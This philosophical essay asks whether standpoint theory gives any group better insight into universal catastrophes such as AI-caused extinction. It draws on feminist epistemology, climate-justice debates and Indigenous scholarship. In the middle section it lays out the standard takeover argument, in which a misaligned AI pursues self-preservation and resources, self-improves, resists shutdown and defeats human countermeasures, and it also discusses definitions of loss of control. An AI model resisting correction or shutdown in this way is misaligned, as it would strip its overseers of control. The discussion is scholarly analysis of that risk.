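# Universal Catastrophic Risks and Epistemic Privilege

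## What standpoint theory claims and what makes a catastrophe universal

Standpoint theory is the view that social position affects what people can know, and that some disadvantaged positions can give better knowledge of some matters. It began in Marxist thought. Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and later the philosopher Georg Lukács held that workers were better placed than factory owners to see that the owners exploited them, and how. In the 1970s and 1980s feminist scholars, among them Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding, extended the idea to women's unpaid work and to race. In all these cases an arrangement harms some people while others gain from it or at least escape its harms. Nobody would gain from human extinction or escape it, and the same seems true of AI systems that no human could direct or stop. The universality argument relies on this contrast.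 It holds that when a danger threatens everyone equally, no social position gives better insight into it. The strength of the argument depends on what standpoint theorists claim and on what exactly everyone would lose.

### The two theses

Tilton and Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* builds standpoint theory from two theses. The situated knowledge thesis is that social location shapes and limits what people know, and also what they take knowledge to be. The epistemic privilege thesis is that positions of powerlessness can bring some advantage in knowing. "Privilege" here means only an advantage in knowing about a given matter, and the person who has it usually has little money or authority. The situated knowledge thesis is much weaker, since someone can accept that bankers and cleaners know different things without thinking that either knows better.

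The standard everyday example is a domestic worker. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie 2003) takes its version from Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*, in which Blanche, a Black domestic worker, fills in for a rich white family's regular help in North Carolina. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she cleans up their messes, takes out their garbage and runs their errands, so she comes across evidence that even close relatives lack. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who knows the local Black community and, through it, a good deal about the white families who employ its members. Blanche is practiced at reading her employers' characters quickly because her living depends on it, and she has no stake in their flattering picture of themselves. She ends up understanding the crime better than almost anyone else in the story.

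Wylie uses the novel as an illustration, and although a novelist can make her heroine right, Collins had already described the same pattern among real domestic workers. The philosopher Rachel Fraser described the underlying asymmetry in *Rachel Fraser*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast. A servant has to understand what her employer wants, she said, while the employer can get by without understanding the servant's world at all. Blanche therefore has to know her employer's household as well as her own.

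Gibert objected that an employer who does no housework has time to read, write and govern, and will learn things that the servant does not. Fraser answered that many standpoint theorists think the extra time helps little if the employer's concepts are faulty. Chemists who explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, could not have fixed the theory by working longer hours. This reply seems fair when the subject is the household, class or race, but less obviously so when it is the orbit of an asteroid.

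*That's Above My Paygrade* (Tilton, 2024) traces the epistemic advantage to evidence, friction and incentives. People whom society pushes into demeaning roles can see that pressure, which is evidence that the roles are not natural. They notice friction between the stereotypes about them and what they know of themselves. Because the arrangement harms them, they also have an incentive to learn how it works. Only some of this applies easily to a danger that would kill everyone. Everyone seems to have the same incentive to understand it, at least in theory, and extinction involves no stereotypes that could conflict with what people know of themselves. Evidence is the more promising source of an advantage.

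### What the defenders concede

Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held that oppressed people automatically know better, though critics often attribute this view to them. She calls oppressed people's epistemic advantage "neither automatic nor all encompassing." Tilton adds that if the advantage were automatic, we could not explain why some marginalized people sincerely believe the ideology that demeans them.

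The advantage is also limited to particular matters. Wylie, developing a point from the philosopher Uma Narayan, gives the example of a worker in a maquiladora, an export plant on the Mexican side of the US border. She knows in detail how managers squeeze more work out of people. But she may have no access to the information that would explain why investors moved the plant there from West Virginia, or why they might move it on to Indonesia. Oppression often includes the denial of schooling, so it can leave people without the tools they need for a causal explanation. This case is perhaps the closest in the literature to a global risk, and it gives reason to doubt that the theory extends easily to such risks, because the worker's closeness to the harm taught her little about its distant cause.

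Philosophers nonetheless disagree about how far the advantage reaches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes Sandra Harding's claim that research starting from women's lives gives less distorted accounts of men's lives too, and of "the whole social order." Tilton treats the limits as an empirical question rather than fixing them in advance. Wylie, in the later paper *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, likewise describes the difference as contingent and specific to a problem or domain. So a standpoint theorist need not claim any special insight into human extinction. The theory does not rule out such insight, but anyone who claims it has to show it for that particular case.

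A further concession is that outsiders can learn what a disadvantaged position reveals. Tilton supports this by comparing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to commit it. Gerda Lerner had criticized that myth in 1972 and credited Black women with seeing through it early. Brownmiller's social position made her mistake more likely, but Lerner's work shows that it was avoidable. This concession has less support than the others. Sharon Crasnow, for example, holds that marginalization is necessary but not sufficient for the advantage.

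Tilton and Toole conclude from standpoint theory that listeners should give special weight to marginalized people's testimony when their experience is relevant, but should not simply defer to their conclusions. Someone who defers accepts a judgment without learning the reasons for it, and then stops inquiring. On this view, if a flood survivor knows something about disasters that a risk analyst does not, the analyst can learn it from her and check it.

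### Achievement or majority vote

Most standpoint theorists also accept the achievement thesis, which says that people achieve a standpoint through shared reflection and struggle, rather than getting one automatically from their social location. The classic method is consciousness-raising, in which people compare their experiences and work out which of their troubles come from social arrangements that could be different.

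*Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich 2025) illustrates the difference with a case borrowed from Toole. Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, fills in her college's accessibility survey. She knows which floors lack automatic door buttons, while her classmate Janie thinks everything seems fine. Elsabeth's answers are better, but Milanovich judges that she does not yet have a standpoint. To gain one, she would have to work out with others why the college tolerates such a building and who else has a similar problem, such as trans students who need a safe bathroom. Milanovich adds that a social location need not be a demographic category. People who work overnight share one, wherever they live and whoever employs them.

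The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, rejects the achievement thesis. He suspects that in practice a group "achieves" its standpoint when it agrees with highly educated theorists, who had already decided the right answer. He instead treats a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among those whom the matter affects and marginalizes. This approach is inspired by W. E. B. Du Bois and supported by Condorcet's jury theorem. Under that theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Bright concludes that others should defer to the majority under certain conditions, which he thinks real oppression often meets. Tilton and Toole advise against such deference.

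Milanovich objects that majorities of oppressed people can hold false beliefs they learned through their oppression, and that a leader who only represents those beliefs cannot challenge them. A count of opinions also leaves out how people came to hold them. To Bright's charge of elitism, Milanovich replies that the work of achieving a standpoint is never finished, and that a standpoint which does not fit the group's experience fails by its own standards. This is a decent answer in principle, though it leaves open who judges the fit. The worry about false beliefs is partly about Condorcet's premise that each voter is more likely right than wrong. If the reverse is true, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

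The choice between the two accounts matters for catastrophes. For Bright, a well-made poll of a marginalized group comes close to measuring its standpoint, while on the achievement thesis it only records what people in that location currently believe. Bright's definition is hard to apply to extinction, which affects everybody and marginalizes nobody in particular, so it is unclear who should vote.

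### Four outcomes that "everyone" covers

Writers on AI risk often call a danger catastrophic without meaning that it would affect everyone. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025), for example, describes catastrophic risks as risks of large-scale harm, and its examples include terrorism and war. Such discussions tend to conflate four outcomes: extinction, permanent loss of control, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a global catastrophe with survivors. Nick Bostrom's and Toby Ord's definitions of existential risk cover the first three. The universality argument needs a stricter definition, on which a universal catastrophe is an event that would kill or permanently disempower all of humanity.

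Extinction is the clearest case of a universal catastrophe. Everyone dies, including whoever caused it, and each person's final loss is the same in kind. Since nobody can testify afterwards, people can learn about extinction only from theory, models and precursors, which are earlier, smaller or partial events that provide evidence about a later catastrophe.

Loss of control is harder to define. Here it means that humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems that shape their fate, but the literature also uses the phrase for much smaller events. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which could happen inside a single company. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, grade such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard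 the harm is to interrupt, on a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The strict grade covers maximally severe and permanent events, and their example is human extinction. This scale may suit emergency planners, but the universality argument has to distinguish loss of control from extinction. Stix and colleagues also found that definitions differ on whether humans could ever regain control, and only a permanent loss would be a universal catastrophe.

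If people survive a permanent loss of control, some of them might live comfortably, but everyone would lose a share in deciding what happens next. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough, and that one group may have control while another has lost it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from a gradual build-up of threats and vulnerabilities, and describes a "passive" form in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A passive loss would be unlikely to reach every office and country at the same time. People also start with unequal shares of control. A president would lose great power,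 while someone who never had a say in the systems that govern her life would lose the prospect of getting one.

In an unrecovered collapse, states, industry and organized science fail across the world and never return, though some people live on. Everyone alive at the time loses something, but a subsistence farmer and a dialysis patient would lose different things in the first month. The outcome is so grave because it is permanent, and most of that harm falls on later generations. The claim that it affects everyone is therefore mainly about humanity over time. Whether the collapse counts as universal in the strict sense depends on what disempowerment means. Humanity as a whole would have lost most of its ability to shape its future, but a surviving village might govern itself much as before.

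In a global catastrophe with survivors, the phrase means only that no part of the world escapes some harm. A failed harvest that starves people in one country and raises the price of bread in another affects both. People differ in exposure, which is being in the path of a hazard, and in vulnerability, which is how badly the hazard harms them. Some may even profit. Standpoint theory applies to such an event much as it applies to a factory, and the universality argument does not apply. A war with survivors could also lead to collapse, and collapse to extinction. Even if extinction affected everyone equally, the earlier harms could still be unequal.

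The question is whether any social position gives people better knowledge of a catastrophe that would kill or permanently disempower everyone. Defenders of the universality argument say no, because a danger that threatens everyone equally gives no one better knowledge of it. Some critics reply that catastrophes affect people unequally, and that those hit first or hardest learn things others do not. Others reply that even if the harm were equal, people would still describe it, estimate it and choose remedies from particular social positions.

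## The case that a threat to everyone gives no group better insight

In April 2026 the journalist Celia Ford argued, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that people who worry about AI catastrophe need far more supporters outside their own circle. Ford cited a maxim common among left-wing community organizers, "center the most impacted," and described whom it would bring in: first-generation college graduates struggling to find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. A reader objected in the comments that the maxim makes no sense as a response to extinction, because extinction "maximally impacts everyone."

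This is one reader's comment, not the settled view of AI safety researchers, but it sums up the universality argument in three words. How well it works as a reply depends on why someone accepts the maxim, and Ford's interviewees gave two different reasons. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, said that the most impacted people will "fight the hardest." If this claim about motivation applied to extinction, everyone should be fighting equally hard, yet existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll that Ford cites. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people who make online content about AI safety, asked of the people now working on the problem, "how do you know how I feel?" The reader's reply has more force against this claim about knowledge, because nobody knows what extinction feels like.

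The reader also applied this reasoning to unemployment, arguing that AI threatens everyone's job regardless of race or sex. The argument is much weaker here because, even if every job disappeared, people would lose theirs in different years and with different savings, and they would be alive afterwards to compare their experiences.

### The argument in premises

The comment contains one premise and a practical conclusion, so the steps between them need filling in. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, had a similar problem with arguments that appear mostly in interviews and blog posts. They rewrote each one as numbered premises, without claiming that any particular person held every step. The universality argument in that form runs as follows:

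1. Some dangers, such as extinction caused by AI, would kill or permanently disempower every human being.
2. A social position gives better insight into a danger only if the people in it stand to lose more from the danger, have experienced it, understand it through the social relations they live in, or have less reason than others to ignore it.
3. When a danger would kill or permanently disempower everyone, social positions do not differ in any of these four ways.
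4. Therefore no social position gives better insight into such a danger.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise is the easiest to attack because it claims to list every route from a person's position to better knowledge. A critic needs only one more route to block the inference from shared danger to shared knowledge. Defenders of the argument concentrate on the third premise, which needs a separate defense for each of the four routes.

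### Who asserts that everyone would die

The best-known statements of the first premise come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In TIME in March 2023, he wrote that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being to die soon afterwards. Humanity could not learn from the mistake and try again "because we are all gone." Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) repeat the claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any person, with anything like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die," and that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

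These passages combine a claim about how likely the catastrophe is with a claim about whom it would reach. The two writers are sometimes a little more cautious about likelihood, as in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, where they write that the technology will kill all of us "with high probability." As Lawfare observed, their real focus is on what would happen if engineers succeeded in building a superintelligence. The universality argument depends only on the claim about reach, so someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a thousand can still accept that it would kill everyone.

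The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is far more guarded. In a single sentence, its signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They give no probability or scenario, and only the word "extinction" implies that everyone would die. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls it crucial to address the harm AI already does.

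All these texts assert a danger to everyone, but none of them discusses whether some standpoints give better insight into it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to persuade people not to build superintelligence, and the signatories wanted to make it easier to discuss extinction in public. The closest is another page of the book's supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it does not matter who wins the race to superintelligence. But that argument is about who builds the machine, and a person could accept it and still think that some people understand the danger better than others.

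### Four reasons to think no position has an advantage

Blanche's employers can misunderstand their own household because the consequences fall mostly on Blanche. Extinction would leave nobody in the employers' position, because everyone would share the outcome. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty has also made this point about climate change. Hinton said much the same of AI, as MIT Sloan reported: "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat."

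Standpoint theory itself can strengthen this point. The philosopher Tanesini, in *Standpoint Then and Now*, describes a reading close to the theory's Marxist origins, on which a standpoint is a body of beliefs, explanations and skills that helps a group pursue its shared interests. Workers and owners have opposed interests, so there are two standpoints to compare. But nearly everyone has an interest in humanity's survival. On this reading, only humanity as a whole would have a standpoint on extinction, and no rival standpoint would exist for comparison.

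This argument works for extinction but less well for irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts as existential catastrophes. If some people survive, groups again have conflicting interests, starting with who survives.

Much of what a disadvantaged person knows better than others comes from experience, as Elsabeth's knowledge of her college's doors does. No living person has experienced human extinction, so there is no first-hand testimony about it for Tilton and Toole's advice to apply to.

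Experiments cannot supply the missing evidence either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that we should not test whether AI could cause extinction unless we are already confident that it could not. Less direct tests usually require building powerful AI, which increases the risk being studied, if that risk is real. The paper therefore recommends looking for theoretical ways to make progress. If we must rely mostly on theory, everyone starts with the same lack of direct evidence, whether they live in a slum or run an AI company.

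Even so, some evidence exists. The reader who objected to Ford's article also wrote that the AI company Anthropic and independent groups such as Redwood Research have now concretely demonstrated the problems that early safety researchers predicted. Their experiments are evidence about precursors. People who can run such experiments know more than people who can't, though a defender of the universality argument would attribute this to equipment and training.

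**The question is technical.** Standpoint theorists make their most confident claims about social relations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on power relations in particular should begin with the lives of marginalized people. Tanesini thinks that the scope of a standpoint is "likely to be limited to knowledge of the social world," since that is where group interests are most likely to affect what people believe. Philosophers who apply the theory to AI, as in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), still describe an advantage in understanding such things as how people's actions help shape oppressive social systems.

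The standard account of why an AI might kill everyone looks very different. It concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and Swoboda and colleagues lay it out in steps:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do.
- Whatever final goal the system ends up with, some intermediate goals will serve it. Staying in operation is one, since a system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything, and gathering resources is another.
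- A system that can improve its own intelligence may do so repeatedly, and become far more capable than any human in a short time.
- When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals, it has reason to resist.
- By then it may be able to anticipate and defeat whatever they try.

None of these steps depends on anyone's race, class or gender. Many critics reject one of them, but a domestic worker and her employer would need the same knowledge of machine learning to judge whether those critics are right. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," so in their view the builder's character doesn't help either.

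This is the most persuasive of the four reasons, but it covers only part of the danger. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second pathway to extinction, in which accidents or malicious people do the damage, for example by using AI to create a pathogen. Who would want to do that, and who might notice them in time, are questions about people. Standpoint theory also applies to somewhat more of natural science than the argument allows. *Standpoint Theory, in Science* (Wylie and Sismondo, 2015) describes how primatologists long assumed that primate society revolves around males. Once researchers deliberately observed females, they gathered substantial new data on what females do and came to see their role as central. This shows that a researcher's social assumptions can distort the study of other animals. The parallel with AI is not close, because monkeys and apes have families and ranks onto which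 an observer can project human ones. It is harder to see what an observer could project onto the claim that a system cannot reach its goal after someone switches it off.

Standpoint theorists explain the ignorance of powerful people partly by their interests. Tanesini writes that the powerful arguably have "strong self-interested reasons not to know" about the arrangements that benefit them. A landlord who lives across town can ignore the wiring in his building without endangering himself, but if he sleeps there, he has as much reason to check it as his tenants do. According to the universality argument, the threat of extinction likewise gives privileged people as much reason to learn about the danger as anyone else. An executive who suppressed the truth about a lethal system would die too, so the privileged have no motive for ignorance that would give the disadvantaged better insight.

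Governments are in a similar position, according to Katzke and Futerman (2024). A state might race to build superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage and puts its own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival therefore has reason to stay out. Of these risks, only loss of control fits the universality argument, because a war or the end of democracy would harm some people far more than others.

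This argument is weaker when the danger is uncertain and some years away, because people can profit before it arrives. Hinton hopes that a shared threat will lead people to cooperate, but he also called the technology's development inevitable under capitalism or competition between countries. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, wrote that if the industry leaders who signed it thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers at once. They inferred that most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off. An executive who believes this can expect years of income first, and so has a motive to judge the danger small or distant.

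A few people may not regard the outcome as a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, asking whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They think most people don't want a rogue AI to kill their families, which is surely right. But they report the opposite view from top AI researchers and executives, whose decisions matter more than most people's.

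### A strong conclusion and a modest one

People who say that extinction threatens everyone may be concluding that social position never affects how well someone understands a universal catastrophe, or only that being among the people AI harms most today gives nobody special authority on extinction. The reader's comment supports the second, more modest conclusion, but it is easily mistaken for proof of the first.

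No one has lived through a universal catastrophe, so no group can claim better insight from having experienced one. A content moderator in Nairobi can testify to what the work does to people and how the company treats its contractors, but not to whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off. Some groups may still judge the danger better than others, because everyone has to rely on theory and precursors, and people's positions may affect which precursors they come across.

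The shared outcome also supports only the modest conclusion. It undercuts the argument that those who suffer most from AI now should have more say about extinction because they have more at stake in it. But people with an equal stake can still differ in what they know, and some may be better placed to notice the danger.

Of the four reasons, only the technical character of the question could support the strong conclusion, and then only for a narrow question. Social position may well give no one better insight into whether self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. But the probability of extinction depends just as much on whether a company would release a system despite its engineers' warnings, which is a different kind of question.

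The claim that nobody gains by ignoring the danger concerns the powerful, not the people AI harms today, so it does not bear on the modest conclusion. If it were always true, it would remove one reason to think that powerful people see the danger less clearly, which would support the strong conclusion without establishing it. But it is not always true, because powerful people can profit in the meantime.

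Occupational knowledge is a further problem for the strong conclusion. An occupation can be a social location, as Milanovich's example of overnight workers shows, and an engineer inside an AI company plainly knows things about its systems that outsiders do not. A defender can reasonably call this expertise or access and restrict the conclusion to disadvantaged positions, but that gives up the claim that position never matters.

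The modest conclusion is much easier to defend, and it should trouble standpoint theorists very little. Wylie and Tilton already hold that an advantage in one matter does not automatically carry over to another. The conclusion also leaves most of the practical dispute unchanged. Lazar and colleagues want to empower groups missing from the list of signatories on the grounds that AI's present harms are more urgent and more concentrated, and that many people in those groups have long been warning about AI's risks to society. They do not claim that these groups have special insight into extinction. Singh's complaint was partly that people who have no voice in designing a solution cannot expect it to benefit them. Someone could accept that extinction would kill everyone alike and still make that complaint about a plan to prevent it.

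## The case that those harmed first or worst know something others do not

Scholars had much the same dispute about climate change a decade before the exchange under Celia Ford's article. Chakrabarty started it in 2009 with his essay *The climate of history* (Eurozine). He argued that a history of capitalism explains only part of the crisis, because human life also depends on conditions, such as a fairly narrow range of temperatures, that matter under capitalism and socialism alike. He suggested that the rich can escape crises of capitalism, but that in the climate crisis "there are no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged." He offered little evidence for this, only a drought in Australia and some fires in wealthy parts of California. He also granted that climate change would worsen inequality and that some people would gain from it for a while.

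### Whether the rich have lifeboats

Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, replied that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. In their view, explanations that blame the whole species are bad analysis and get in the way of action. They also objected that the rich will have lifeboats. In a 2016 collection of responses to Chakrabarty's essay, Kathleen McAfee likewise wrote that rich people may face the same storms as everyone else but have lifeboats. Jessica Barnes doubted the example of fires in California, since a fire probably does less harm to a household with insurance, fire protection and a car to leave in.

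Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, answered that he had meant only that the rich could not escape the crisis. He agreed that the poor suffer more for now, and that a collapse of the human population would also hurt them much more. Rich and poor "are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected." He found it ironic that left-wing scholars shared an assumption with rich people who expect to buy their way out of any amount of warming. He also asked why rich nations, which "were never known for their altruism," would do anything about climate change if only the poor were in danger. This explains why it would be useful for rich people to think they are in danger, but it isn't evidence that they are. His better argument is that the climate could pass a tipping point, after which runaway warming might cause a mass extinction that even the richest people could not live through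 comfortably. He later kept to this middle position. His *Author's Response*, a reply to critics of his 2021 book, calls the history of capitalism and empire a "necessary but insufficient" framework.

Once he had explained himself, the remaining disagreement was largely about how far ahead to look. Wealth buys a good deal of protection in the early decades of warming, but might buy none at the end of a runaway process. This dispute was about who gets hurt. Malm and Hornborg could be right that the rich have lifeboats even if people without them understand the danger no better than people with them. To answer the universality argument, a critic also has to show that people who are hit first or hardest learn something that others miss.

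### Peoples whose world has already ended

The philosopher Kyle Whyte (2019), in *Climate change: an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, writes that for Indigenous peoples climate change is "bad, but not unprecedented." One of his examples is his own people, the Potawatomi. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some of them to move from the Great Lakes to what are now Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and different plants and animals. Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* lists what many people dread about the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and sudden relocation, and argues that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of it. Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, suggested to Whyte that when colonial rule cuts a people off from a plant or animal they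 depend on, the loss is comparable to the species' extinction.

Other writers say the same of their own communities. Larry Gross, whom Whyte quotes, writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse." *The End of the World, for Whom?* describes its author's family, and colleagues in the climate justice movement, as having grown up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds." Whyte goes further, saying he has never seen a settler American or Canadian imagine a climate future ecologically worse than what Indigenous peoples have endured. His claim may well hold for climate fiction, but it would not hold for a scenario in which everyone dies.

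Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, make a similar complaint about the literature on human extinction and global catastrophic risks, asking "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" The political theorist Joe Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, cites them for the view that the end of the world often stands for the fears of prosperous people in the Global North. *Earth beyond repair* makes the related point that American disaster films portray a frailty common to all humans, and so avoid the question of who was responsible. The complaint is fair when writers say "the world" but mean the comforts of one part of it. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the death of everyone on Earth would end every group's world.

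Davidson's own argument comes closer to standpoint theory. An apocalypse, in this usage, is a vision of the future in which catastrophe destroys the familiar institutions and practices of the present. Many political theorists distrust such visions because people who see only one possible future stop debating alternatives, which suits authoritarians. Davidson replies that a great deal depends on who holds the vision:

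- An "apocalypse from below" comes from a movement of oppressed people. They cannot gain equality within the existing order, Davidson argues, because that order depends on excluding them. Imagining its end therefore gives them an accurate picture of their situation and some hope of a different one. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet," for example, a comet devastates New York, and a Black man named Jim can suddenly eat at a hotel that had been segregated.
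- An "apocalypse from above" comes from people who already have other options, and it hides those options. Davidson's examples include Silicon Valley billionaires who say that the only way to survive nuclear war or misaligned AI is to escape to a bunker or a space colony.

The contrast is useful, but it is mostly about politics. On this account, oppressed people learn from an apocalyptic vision that their society cannot treat them as equals without changing completely, but they don't learn how likely a catastrophe is. Davidson also borrows from Patricia Hill Collins the point that such knowledge is "unfinished," and adds that experience of one form of oppression does not transfer to another. A warning can also be true when it comes from someone powerful, since a billionaire who is wrong about the bunker could still be right about the AI. However, Davidson's point about hidden options supports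 Lazar and colleagues' complaint about the executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, because those executives could stop building the systems they warn about.

### What survivors are supposed to have learned

The most familiar claim is that people closest to a hazard see its early signs. Whyte has heard many hundreds of Indigenous people testify about changes such as shifting seasons, thinning sea ice and more severe weather. Someone who travels over sea ice has good reason to notice when it thins, and may notice before a distant researcher does. But this advantage exists only if the hazard appears in some places before others and people can observe it without special equipment. Climate change meets these conditions better than a dangerous AI system would, since the first signs of danger from the AI might appear only in a company's internal tests.

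Whyte has stronger evidence on how institutions fail. Many Indigenous communities in the Arctic and on the Gulf of Mexico face relocation as the sea rises. They live in vulnerable places only because they had to give up a more mobile way of life and settle permanently on small islands to make way for US settlement. On the West Coast, climate change threatens fish whose habitats were already in trouble because the United States had not respected treaty rights to protect them. Some tribes in the Southwest have been slow to adopt renewable energy, which Whyte attributes to the United States reorganizing their governments in the twentieth century in ways that promoted dependence on fossil fuels. In each case an earlier policy created the vulnerability, and a model of the physical hazard alone would leave that out. A historian could find these policies in an archive but would have to know to look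 for them, while the people who live with the consequences already know to look.

They also know that attempts at rescue can do harm. Whyte (2022), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, recalls US missionaries and teachers who broke up Indigenous families because they believed they were saving souls and averting a spiritual catastrophe. He argues that people now cite climate change to justify colonial harms in the same way. People with this history have good reason to ask what an emergency plan will do to them, and outsiders who trust the planners may not think to ask. This lesson seems to apply to other dangers more easily than the lesson about sea ice does, because people can use any sufficiently frightening threat to justify harm.

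The lessons about survival are harder to assess. The Anishinaabe peoples traditionally changed their institutions with the seasons, moving authority among clans, bands, villages and other groups as the ecosystem changed. Such arrangements might help after a collapse, when fixed institutions stop working. *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (Whyte, 2016) describes Indigenous conservationists who learn from old relationships with particular plants and animals and adapt them to present problems. The St. Regis Mohawk Tribe built its 2013 climate plan around such relationships. Whyte offers these efforts as inspiring examples but does not compare their results with those of other plans.

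Some scholars object to collecting survival lessons from oppressed peoples. In *After the end of the world?*, Farai Chipato and David Chandler (2023) report Delf Rothe's charge that Western theorists value Indigenous knowledge only so far as white people can use it to guarantee their own survival. Chipato and Chandler want to end the present world, which they see as built on antiblackness, rather than salvage it. Davidson's oppressed movements share this aim, which complicates the case for consulting survivors. A risk researcher who asks survivors how to preserve civilization may hear that this one should not be preserved. Knowing more about catastrophe would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

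Finally, colonized peoples know what it is like to meet a far stronger power. Drawing on several historians, Whyte suggests that the Anishinaabe expected US settlers to accept some of the same rules they did, and were surprised by how the settlers behaved. The settlers assumed that they already held title to the land, saw no need for the kinship ties through which the Anishinaabe formed relationships with others, and dismissed women's leadership. Whyte calls this reading speculative, and describes the whole article as "a speculative account."

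If he is right, the case is a useful precedent for loss of control over AI. It shows that a people can survive while losing most of its power to decide its own future, and that laws and schools can do much of the damage. It may also give us reason not to assume that a stronger party will keep to familiar terms. The comparison is clearly limited, though, because the settlers were human beings who wanted land, and their descendants still have courts in which tribes can sue. Nobody knows whether an AI that escaped human control would want anything comparable or leave people any similar recourse.

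### A blind person in a burning house

Sheri Wells-Jensen and SJ Beard (2023), in *We Have to Include Everyone*, apply a similar argument to disabled people and the study of existential risk. Wells-Jensen is blind, and Beard is legally blind and neurodivergent. Their chapter begins with Wells-Jensen's visit to a high school theater class, where students improvised scenes in which a fire breaks out while they are in a living room with a blind companion. In every scene the others rescued the blind person, who never helped. But in a real fire the lights may fail and smoke may make eyesight almost useless. A blind person might then be the best guide to the door, being used to moving around without sight.

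The classroom story is an anecdote, and Wells-Jensen and Beard support the claim about real fires with reasoning rather than records of actual fires. The reasoning is plausible, and it illustrates epistemic privilege, since the condition that puts someone at a disadvantage in most buildings helps her in this one. Her advantage is specific, though, because knowing how to find the door in the dark would not help her tell, before the fire started, whether the wiring was dangerous.

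Wells-Jensen and Beard's argument about forecasting mixes evidence with conjecture. They cite research on superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, who tend to be open-minded and to accept that chance affects how life turns out. They "would contend" that people who live in a world designed for others are likely to have these traits, but as far as they know, nobody working on superforecasting has considered the question. They then rely on research suggesting that forecasting benefits from a range of perspectives. This is a good reason to include disabled people, but it is equally a reason to include anyone else whose perspective is missing, so it does not show that disabled people have a particular advantage.

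The evidence that disabled people already strengthen the field is weaker still. Beard reports that neurodivergence has helped them be a creative research partner, and that others have told them the same. The chapter also cites an informal survey of readers of the blog *Slate Star Codex*, which found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. Many existential risk researchers read the blog, but most of its readers presumably work in other fields, and the survey did not measure anyone's work. Wells-Jensen and Beard also suggest that disabled people might adapt to life in space more easily than others, a possibility that projects such as Mission: AstroAccess have only begun to explore.

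Other examples in the chapter show what the world loses by excluding people, not that exclusion gives them special insight. Alan Turing warned on BBC radio in 1951 that machines might come to think better than people, a danger he considered "remote but not astronomically remote." Within months the police had begun investigating his homosexuality, which set off the events leading to his death, and the world lost one of the first people to take this danger seriously. But Turing saw the danger because he understood computers, and nothing in the chapter suggests that being gay helped him see it.

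Wells-Jensen and Beard make their most direct claim about AI near the end, where they suggest that the people who best understand its downsides may be prisoners, or people living through wars in which armies have used autonomous weapons, rather than technical experts. They cite nothing for this and present it only as a possibility. It is plausible for harms that prisons and armies cause with AI, but much less plausible for the inner workings of the systems.

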